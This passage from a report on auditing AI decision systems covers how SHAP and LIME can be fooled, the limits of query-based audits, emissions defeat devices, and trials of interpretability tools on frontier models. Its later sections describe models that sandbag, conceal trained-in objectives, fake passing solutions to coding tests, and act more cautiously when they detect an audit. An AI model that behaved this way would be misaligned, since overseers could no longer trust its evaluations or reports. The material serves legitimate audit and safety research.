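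None of these models was designed to fool Rule of Thumb. The usual trick would not work on it, because it never queries the model with artificial records. To fool it, a firm that knew of the method would have to change its real decisions or tamper with the log. The trials were also easy in one respect, because the original classifiers used only the sensitive feature.

Correlated features make the check harder. Suppose an auditor applies the squared-error version of the method to the income-based lender in the earlier table, hiding each feature half the time. A high income then scores +0.54, and membership of group X scores +0.08, although the lender never reads group membership. Group membership scores above 0 because it helps to predict the decision whenever income is hidden. Interactions between features also make the check harder. If a lender approved only high earners in one group and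 only low earners in the other, with incomes evenly split in both, neither feature alone would predict the decision, and both would score 0.

Rule of Thumb is therefore closer to the comparison of real decisions than to SHAP. It gives the same report for all 16 three-field models, so it can help an auditor learn what the decisions track but not which fields the model reads.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

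SHAP scores can mislead even when the firm reporting them is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can be no better than guessing as evidence of how a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, and SHAP has both. First, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as the background sample. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

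The question is what happens to the output when one feature moves within a chosen range around a person's actual value. Suppose an auditor has a test that uses only the scores to separate models that respond in that range from models that do not. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's lowest chance of flagging a model that responds, and specificity is its lowest chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken over all such models. If the test flags every responsive model at least 90% of the time, it clears some unresponsive models no more than about 10% of the time, so its worst-case performance is no better than flagging models at random 90% of the time.

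The feature must vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

A model with income as its only input shows why the scores fail. Income's SHAP score is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the background sample. Suppose the applicant earns $50,000 and the auditor asks how the model responds between $45,000 and $55,000. Half the people in the background sample have incomes spread evenly over that range.

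| Model | Output at $50,000 | Output across the range | Output outside the range | Average output | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | 0.6 | 0.6 throughout | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Responsive | 0.6 | Rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Income gets a positive score in the model whose output does not change with income within the range, and a score of zero in the model whose output does. Both scores depend on people whose incomes are far from the applicant's.

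The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks trained in the ordinary way, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. On almost all of them, SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in identifying whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

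*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. A less flexible model therefore does not fully solve the problem if its inputs are strongly correlated. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together.

The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover every case. Attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. Extra knowledge about the data or training process could also make scores informative. The theorem's conditions exclude yes-or-no features, and the researchers expect the proof to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. An auditor therefore should not cite the theorem as proof that SHAP must fail for a field such as sex recorded as 0 or 1, though the three-field example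 shows that it can.

Nor does the theorem rule out asking the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an auditor can test for sensitivity by changing the feature at random within the range and watching the output. If the output can change no faster than L times the input, n queries detect a change of size ε within a range of width δ with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features, which is practical for most lending models. But the guarantee depends on a limit on how fast the output can change, and a model that switches abruptly to an innocuous rule on artificial records may exceed any limit the auditor assumes.

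### What queries alone cannot settle

An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. It also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if the firm can recognise an audit query, an ability the altered models exploit.

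Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The three-field lender is an exception only because an auditor can try all eight possible records. A model with many more fields could apply a discriminatory rule to a narrow set of records, and the auditor would have no reason to try any of those records.

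The firm may also change its model after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every model in a known family that agrees with the answers already given. Suppose an auditor queries a lender's model about 500 of its 1,000 female applicants and 500 of its 1,000 male applicants, and the model approves half of each group. If the lender can switch to any model that preserves those answers, it could refuse all the remaining women and approve all the remaining men. The approval rates would then be 25% for women and 75% for men.

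Knowing the type of model narrows the possibilities. If the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a single income cut-off, ten well-chosen queries are enough to locate that cut-off among 1,000 applicants with different incomes. A model made of a thousand decision trees has no such shortcut, so the auditor would do better to record its hash.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and internal test results. Either kind could expose the models that Slack and colleagues built, because those models contain a separate component for recognising artificial records. If a firm trained 50 models and kept the one with the best SHAP scores, the weights would show no trace of that selection, but the firm's development records might.

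While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for accuracy, which an auditor can measure on real cases without seeing any code. It is much less convincing for checking whether a model relies on a feature, as the 16 three-field models show.

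An auditor who inspects the weights may still not learn whether the report is true. In separate studies, Heo, Anders and Dimanov and their colleagues altered networks without adding a separate component that an auditor could find, and these networks fooled attribution methods that use gradients from inside the model. For language models, researchers can measure how often inspection succeeds by planting flaws and having auditors look for them.

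Firms often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk, such as software that lets auditors run their own analyses without copying the weights, or a secure room on the firm's premises, which they compare to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Existing laws may not give regulators even black-box access. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU's AI Act as giving regulators the datasets behind a high-risk system but not, in normal circumstances, the ability to run new data through it. Such a regulator could not run SHAP on the real model, but it could still compare recorded decisions or use Rule of Thumb if the data include the model's outputs.

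### Proofs that the firm ran the stated calculation

An auditor can use cryptography to check a firm's calculation without seeing its model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) adapted LIME so that a firm can supply such a proof with each explanation. They tried the approach on neural networks and random forests (models made of many decision trees).

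The firm first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. When the firm sends an applicant a decision and a LIME explanation, it attaches a proof that both came from the committed model by the agreed procedure. This would prevent the firm from explaining one model while using another, or editing the scores afterwards. If the protocol also fixes the random numbers, the firm cannot rerun LIME until it gets a result it likes.

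None of this makes the explanation faithful. The altered three-field lender could commit to its model, run LIME honestly and produce a valid proof that A scored about 0, because LIME does give that score for that model. A proof of the calculation also doesn't show that the applicant's data are accurate or that the prescribed settings are sensible.

Such proofs would be more useful for the audit's first check. If every decision came with a proof that the committed model had produced it, an auditor could confirm, without visiting the firm's server, that the firm was using the model under examination. The auditor would still have to compare the decisions about real people.

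## Whether an audit rule should name a method or a property

An auditor can run the checks described above only if the firm cooperates or the rule requires it to. If a table of SHAP scores is enough to comply, the firm has little reason to allow anything more. The drafter therefore has to decide whether the rule should name a method, a property of the model, or both.

Other fields of regulation have for decades chosen between what scholars call design standards, which prescribe how to comply, and performance standards, which prescribe only the result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies discussed the two. A performance standard can be loose, such as requiring a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or tight, such as requiring it to keep them at least three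 feet from the track. The sample property rule for the lender, which forbids reliance on a protected attribute, is loose because it does not define how much reliance counts or how to measure it.

### The case for naming a method

Small firms benefit most from a rule that names a method. A lender with two data scientists can install SHAP for free and follow its documentation, whereas proving a property may require a statistician and a lawyer. Workshop participants noted that some firms would rather have exact instructions than pay to work out their own way to comply.

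A named method also makes enforcement easier. An inspector can see at once that a SHAP table is missing, but needs judgement to decide whether a firm's own proof is good enough. According to Coglianese and Nash, inspectors who are used to checklists find it hard to switch to judging how well a facility performs. Many firms are also wary of loose standards because they give inspectors more discretion.

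Naming a method also makes reports comparable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on explanations drawn from a model's internal workings, starts from the principle that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. If one lender files SHAP scores and another files LIME scores, a regulator cannot tell whether differences between the reports come from the lenders or only from the methods.

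*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent argument for fixing the method in advance. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have reversed a decision. In one of the paper's examples, a loan model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of five sets of changes would have secured the loan. If the lender prefers the fewest changes, the best explanation has two: an income of €28,000 and being a man.

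To avoid sending that letter, the lender switches to another standard measure, the distance between the old and new records after rescaling. The best explanation is now an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the explanation that mentions gender. The lender can say afterwards that it ranks explanations by distance, and an auditor would have little ground to object.

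Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor could rarely detect cherry-picked explanations, even with full access to the procedure. Legitimate choices often changed the quality of the explanations more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures rather than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

A rule that fixed the measure would have stopped this lender from switching. But it would have exposed the role of gender only if the regulator had happened to choose the number of changes rather than the distance. Fixing the method removes the firm's choice, but the result may still be uninformative.

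Some researchers argue that SHAP in particular deserves official status. *SHARC* (2026), a proposal for explaining the models banks use to calculate their capital needs, links SHAP's mathematical properties to regulators' demands for completeness and consistency. But SHAP still has those properties when applied to the altered three-field lender, and its report on that lender is misleading.

Naming a method also does not make reports comparable. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) compared SHAP programs built for particular types of model with the general-purpose version on 200 cases. The results agreed only moderately, and the paper concludes that the programs are not interchangeable. A method rule would have to specify the program and all the settings discussed earlier to make reports comparable, which would make the rule longer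 and more expensive to follow.

### The case against naming a method

Workshop participants suggested that a design standard might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. SHAP and LIME do not work well when the firm has something to hide, because a firm that knows the method in advance can alter its model, or train 50 models and deploy the one with the best scores.

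A rule that names a method can also keep requiring it after better ones appear or researchers learn how to defeat it. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) reports that the European Parliament's June 2023 proposal for the AI Act required "all technical means available in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of art" to make a system's output interpretable. The final Article 13 omits those words. They would have let the duty change without an amendment, but the most widely acknowledged technique is not always the most reliable.

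A firm that has followed the rule may cite its compliance as a defence when its model harms someone. US credit law explicitly protects lenders who follow the official commentary in good faith. Such protection is fair if the method works, but otherwise a wrongly refused applicant may have to argue against both a clean report and the official guidance behind it.

Several workshop participants noted that prescriptive standards can be a "fig leaf" that hides how little anyone knows about the results they produce. Clause 8.1 of the draft annex on medicine manufacturing has this problem because it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the methods it recommends give true reports.

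Witzel and colleagues argue that policymakers should first decide whether a post-hoc explanation is acceptable at all, especially in high-risk uses. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The three run a company that sells explainable AI, and their paper presents a new technique for building such models, so they would benefit from this policy. The argument is still sound for firms that could use a readable model without losing much accuracy. But a readable model can discriminate in ways that are hard to see. Someone could read the rule "approve if I and T differ" without realising that it approves exactly the applicants with A = 1.

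These arguments rest mostly on reasoning and individual cases. Coglianese and Nash looked for a systematic empirical comparison of performance standards with other types of rule and found none. More than a decade later, in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese still described the superiority of performance standards as largely theoretical.

### Volkswagen passed the test

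The Volkswagen case shows how a property rule can fail. US law limited the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that a car could emit and let the manufacturer decide how to meet the limit. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every vehicle sold in the country needed a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency tested emissions in a laboratory, using standard driving cycles that manufacturers knew in advance.

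Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the software detected tests from clues including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

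Volkswagen's deception lasted nearly seven years. Regulators discovered it only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road, Coglianese writes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review).

EPA had seen the same trick before. In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, and manufacturers programmed them to pass it but pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the trucks emitted over a million excess tons of NOx, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, then the largest sum EPA had collected in an enforcement case.

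Volkswagen could not defend itself by pointing to the tests it had passed, because US law separately banned "defeat devices", which switch off or bypass emission controls. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. An audit rule should likewise ban models built to behave differently under audit. But the ban did not deter Volkswagen, probably because the official tests were so unlikely to expose a defeat device.

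### What on-road testing changed

In September 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced extra tests. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions they could reasonably expect in normal use. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the tests would include driving on roads. EPA kept the NOx limit and the standard laboratory cycles. The main change was that manufacturers could no longer predict every test. Bunker's letter cited an existing regulation, so EPA did not need a new law.

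Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable measuring equipment, as well as an improved laboratory test. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) describes road tests of 117 cars by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most diesels approved before the change emitted far more NOx than their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits.

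This is good evidence that the new test changed how manufacturers built cars, but it did not come from a controlled experiment, and the Volkswagen scandal and stricter market checks could also have contributed. JRC helped develop the road test, so it has some interest in the test's success.

The road test also has limits. *How clean are current diesel vehicles*, from the German motoring association ADAC, reports low emissions from newer diesels in most tests but values above the limit after cold starts at −7 °C. Similarly, American airbags originally had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They met that standard but killed some children and smaller adults. A property rule therefore has to specify which people or products it covers.

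The 16 three-field models also show that nobody can measure a model's reliance on a feature as directly as an inspector can measure NOx at the exhaust pipe. Where the law allows, a regulator who wants an enforceable property should therefore define it by how decisions vary across real applicants, not by which fields the model reads.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, first worked out which properties each of the Act's explanation duties requires. For the technical documentation under Article 11, for example, they concluded that explanations must be faithful, stable and hard to manipulate. They then ranked ten explanation methods by scoring them from 1 to 5 on each property. For adversarial robustness, SHAP got 4 and LIME got 1.

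These scores are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers reviewed the literature and changed every one. The researchers caution that the scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods in the study and do not prove compliance.

SHAP's 4 also doesn't measure the robustness an audit needs. The paper defines adversarial robustness as resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead, but an audited firm can alter the model itself. The paper gives no specific reason for the score and does not cite the experiments in which Slack and colleagues fooled both SHAP and LIME. Popoola and Sheppard, whose survey appeared a month later, conclude that such attacks can comprehensively deceive both methods.

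No single robustness score for a method can apply to every model and firm. SHAP gave accurate attributions for the honest three-field lender and misleading ones for the altered lender, and a biased background sample can distort its attributions even when nobody has altered the model. A single score for SHAP would have to average over these situations, and nobody knows how common each is.

A relative score is easier to defend, because Slack and colleagues found SHAP's artificial records harder to recognise than LIME's. But a three-point gap looks too large, because in most of Rawal and colleagues' trials, the altered models pushed the sensitive feature out of first place about as often with SHAP as with LIME.

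The choice of score affects the final ranking. Sovrano and colleagues group the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calculate a method's score for each group as

Σ (λ × score) / Σ λ

Here λ is 1 for a property the Act requires, 0.75 for one it favours and 0.5 for one it partly requires. Each score is divided by 5 first. The method's overall score is the average of the groups that apply. Under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, stability counts fully and adversarial robustness counts half. SHAP has a 4 for both, so its robustness score is 0.8. If its adversarial robustness were 1, like LIME's, the result would be (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.6. The same substitution gives these overall results:

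| Part of the AI Act | SHAP's published score and rank | With 1 for adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | 0.80, first | 0.73, first |
| Articles 13 and 14 | 0.84, first | 0.69, second |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | 0.76, first | 0.66, fifth of six |

RuleSHAP, which Sovrano developed, is the new leader in the last two rows. It uses SHAP scores to help build if-then rules, so it may well share SHAP's weakness. A drafter would do better to use the paper's list of required properties than its ranking of methods, and to require evidence that each property holds for the particular model.

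### Designs between the two

Coglianese and Nash describe design and performance standards as the ends of a spectrum, and many workable rules combine them. A regulator could also leave more to the firm through management-based regulation, which *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes as a system where firms assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. That could work for a cooperative firm, but it would let a dishonest lender choose which risks to look for and how to check for them.

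An open list, such as "SHAP, LIME or similar", is easy to follow and extend, but it lets a firm file the most favorable result unless the rule requires results from every listed method.

If a rule names a method as a minimum, the regulator gets a comparable table from each firm, and the auditor can still demand more. This works best when the rule also requires a result. American passenger trains, for example, must use a design that absorbs some of the force of a crash, and they must absorb a specified amount in crash tests. A rule could likewise require both SHAP scores from every lender and similar approval rates for similar applicants.

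Some rules let a firm use another method if it performs as well as the named one. These rules should measure performance by how accurately a method describes what the model does. If a rule instead required results similar to SHAP's, it would reject a method that correctly identified A as the main factor for the altered lender, because SHAP gives a different answer.

A rule could instead let the firm choose any method but require proof that the method works on the firm's own model. For example, an auditor could train a copy of the model to use a forbidden feature and see whether the method reveals it. If it does, the method can find an ordinary fault, though it might still miss one that the firm has deliberately hidden. The auditor should run the test because firms that interpret their own models and data risk what a workshop participant called "legitimate self-delusion."

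Scheduled revisions can keep a standard from going out of date. ICCT (2016), from the research group that commissioned the Volkswagen road tests, describes how Europe introduced its road emissions test in four stages. At first, road measurements were only for monitoring. From 2017, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for a diesel. The multiplier later fell to 1.43 and then, in 2023, to 1.1, or 88 milligrams. The stages gave manufacturers time to adapt and regulators time to improve their equipment.

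A rule that names SHAP could expire after three years unless the regulator tested SHAP against the latest attacks and renewed the rule. But a schedule can be too slow to keep up with new attacks. Researchers began studying the European road test for car emissions in 2007, ten years before it became compulsory, whereas Slack and colleagues published an attack on SHAP only three years after the method appeared.

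The best response to a firm that prepares for the audit is to use tests it cannot foresee. Suppose a regulator publishes ten valid tests, and the auditor picks some at random after the firm has frozen its model. A firm that has prepared its model for six of them would pass a two-test audit a third of the time, but it would pass a four-test audit only about 7% of the time. The tests must differ in kind, because if all ten ran the model on artificial records, one trick might defeat them all.

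If the rule named a property, firms would still know in advance the property, the tolerated error and the range of conditions, just as car manufacturers know the NOx limit without knowing every route an inspector might drive. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which covers the most capable AI systems, treats how specific to be as a separate choice for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A drafter could put the property in legislation, the tolerated error in regulation and the tests in standards, which experts can revise more easily.

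### Clause 8.1 as a property rule

The rewrite of clause 8.1 below describes what a manufacturer must show, whereas the draft that EMA was still revising in mid-2026 recommends techniques. The rewrite keeps the word "should" because the annex is guidance. "Regulated user" is the draft's term for the manufacturer that uses the model.

Before testing, the regulated user should list the features that ought not to affect the model's decisions, such as lighting, camera or site ("excluded features"). It should then show that the model makes the same decision about the same item when these features vary, separately or together, as they do in the intended use. This claim covers every subgroup in the intended use, including rare variations. An assessor with no role in developing or selling the model should select the items and tests after the regulated user has frozen the model, and the developers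 should not learn the selection before testing ends. The evidence should consist of pairs of records that describe the same item and differ only in excluded features. Edited or generated records count only if the assessor confirms that they could occur in the intended use. For each excluded feature and subgroup, the evidence should show with 95% confidence that the decision changes in fewer than 1% of pairs, with a stricter limit where a change could release a defective product. The assessor should also search for excluded features missing from the list. Attribution methods may help with this search, but their scores alone do not prove the claim. The regulated user bears the burden of proof, so the model should not enter operation if the evidence does not establish the claim. Passing the test does not excuse a model that recognises tests or fails in use.

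To test the model that inspects photographs of tablets, the assessor could photograph the same tablets under each production line's lamp. If the model rejected tablets because of a dim lamp, many of its decisions would change. The photographs are all real, so the test avoids the main weakness of SHAP and LIME. To test the tool that classifies departures from normal procedure, staff could describe the same event in the vocabulary of each site.

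Matched pairs are easier to make for tablets than for people. Nobody can photograph the same loan applicant as a member of another ethnic group, so a lending version of the clause would have to rely on similar applicants or realistic counterparts, which have the difficulties described earlier.

The redraft builds on other parts of the annex, in which PIC/S already expects firms to divide inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site or equipment, and to test enough data in each for adequate statistical confidence. PIC/S also expects firms to investigate failed tests and detect unauthorised changes to a model in use.

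### What the redraft would cost

Testing is probably the largest burden. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions change, an assessor needs to test 299 pairs and find no changes. Three excluded features and four subgroups make 12 combinations, which require 3,588 pairs in total. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 pairs for each combination.

Good models could also fail. The table shows a model's chance of passing one test of 299 pairs, depending on how often its decisions really change.

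| True rate of changed decisions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A model with half the tolerated error would therefore usually fail. A larger test could allow some changed decisions, which would let more good models pass without weakening the standard. With 473 pairs, for instance, the assessor could accept one at the same level of confidence. A regulator could also tolerate more error in decisions that do little harm.

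These costs would hurt small manufacturers most, especially those that buy a model from a supplier and must pay for an independent assessor. Reports would also be harder to compare, because each firm would write its own list of excluded features. The regulator could reduce both problems by publishing sample lists and test plans. But Coglianese and Nash note that voluntary codes of practice sometimes turn into the prescriptive rules they were meant to replace, so the regulator would need to keep accepting other evidence.

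### How a firm could still game it

A firm could leave an awkward feature off the list or claim it is relevant to quality. The assessor would find some omissions by searching for them, but a regulator would have to settle disputes about relevance. The firm could also define its subgroups so broadly that a serious fault at one small site would not show up in the average.

Repeated testing is another risk. A model whose decisions change in exactly 1% of pairs has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-pair test. If the firm could take the test 14 times with new items, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once. The firm should therefore have to register every test before running it and report all the results.

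A model can also satisfy the clause for a bad reason. One that rejects every tablet passes because its decision never changes. Coglianese calls this kind of problem tunnel vision. His example is child-resistant medicine bottles, which some adults left open because they were so hard to open. The tablet model would fail the annex's separate accuracy requirements, so the regulator should apply those requirements as well as the clause.

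Finally, the firm could try to detect the test. If the assessor photographed each tablet twice in a row, software around the model could notice the repetition and return the same answer. The assessor could make this harder by mixing the tablets into normal production on different days. An inspector could later do the same without warning, much like testing a car's emissions on the road.

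## How well interpretability tools find hidden behaviour in frontier models

The auditor of the three-field lender knew which field the law ruled out, but the auditor of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) doesn't know in advance which faults to look for. The model accepts any text and may have a fault nobody has thought to test for, such as a slant towards one country's interests in policy discussions. An interpretability audit looks for such faults by using the model's internal activity as evidence about its goals or behaviour.

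The attack that Slack and colleagues built exploits the artificial records in SHAP and LIME, so it does not carry over directly to interpretability tools, which can read a model's activity while it answers an ordinary prompt. But most audit prompts are still written as tests, and a frontier model may recognise a test even if nobody built it to do so. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer ones no longer do.

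An audit may therefore miss a behaviour because the developer conceals it to get its product released, or because training has produced a model that does not show it under test. The second case has no equivalent in lending. A developer could want the truth, give its auditors full access and still publish a report that wrongly clears the model. An independent auditor guards against a developer that slants its findings, but does not help if the model behaves well whenever it detects an audit.

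### What the tools read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Much of that output comes from neurons, units that each produce one number, called an activation. A large model produces thousands of activations per token at every layer.

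A probe is the simplest tool for reading them. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. For new text, the probe calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples, though they may do so for the wrong reason. If the dishonest examples contained more negations than the honest ones, the probe would partly detect negation.

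A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

Each entry d is a fixed list of numbers, and its a measures how active the entry is. Researchers call the entries features, but they are not the input features that SHAP scores. To label an entry, a person or another model reads the passages in which it is most active and guesses what they have in common, for example "AI regulation".

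An attribution graph shows how a model produced one output. Suppose a model answers "John" when asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. A program works backwards from that word, estimating how much each active unit pushed the model towards "John", then how much earlier units contributed to those, until it reaches the prompt. It drops the small contributions and draws the rest as arrows. Researchers can then switch off a unit in the graph to see whether the answer changes. The units can be dictionary entries or neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing procedure that uses neurons. Like a SHAP report, a graph explains one output, so the auditor must first find an output worth explaining.

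The newest tools are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of their information.

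The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards true descriptions. The two copies could in principle settle on phrases that work as a code between them but mislead a human reader. In tests on three Claude models, however, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Activation oracles, a related tool, answer an auditor's questions about a list of activations.

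### Trials with planted flaws

Nobody can calculate how often interpretability tools find hidden behaviour in real frontier models, because nobody has a full list of that behaviour. Planted-flaw trials avoid this problem. The organisers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it.

In a March 2025 trial, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The trial also included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors report one that isn't there.

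AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from 2024 that is far from today's frontier. The behaviours included flattering every user and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training the model either on sample conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models in two ways not to admit the behaviour. One method used example replies that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised replies that gave the behaviour away. The combinations produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

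The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model in each set-up and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them read the audited model's internal activity. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies. The most successful version had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

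The five white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped with some models and hurt with others.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Examples | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Sample conversations | Examples | Changed by less than 1 percentage point |
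| Invented documents | Examples and penalties | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Sample conversations | Examples and penalties | Fell by 3.8 points |

Testing on only one kind of model would have given auditors misleading advice, because the tools did well enough to recommend on the models in the first row but not on those in the last. The black-box tools' results also varied by model. Continuing raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on the first kind of model, but on the last kind, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points and nine of the 12 did worse.

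The cases in the four rows may not resemble flaws that arise by accident when a developer trains a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models with such flaws, because narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's activity.

The tools' rankings also varied by behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. In the version trained on documents without penalties, the agent found this in one attempt out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. It succeeded by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced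 users who said they were from Anthropic, and then comparing how the model treated people from different labs.

A tool can make an auditing agent less successful by giving it false leads. One white-box tool steered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had the right clue and did not use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder turned up an entry about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A stronger agent might have followed up the clue, so the results partly reflect the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, which served as the agent.

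The scoring was generous, because an agent that reported nine wrong findings and one right one counted as successful. Every model in the trial had a hidden behaviour, so the trial could not measure how often the tools report one in a model that has none. A regulator deciding whether to block a release would also need to know that rate.

### False accusations in the sandbagging trial

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging, which means scoring lower on a capability test than the model could. Developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. Each sandbagging model had a hidden trigger that restored its full performance, which proved that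 it had the ability.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly.

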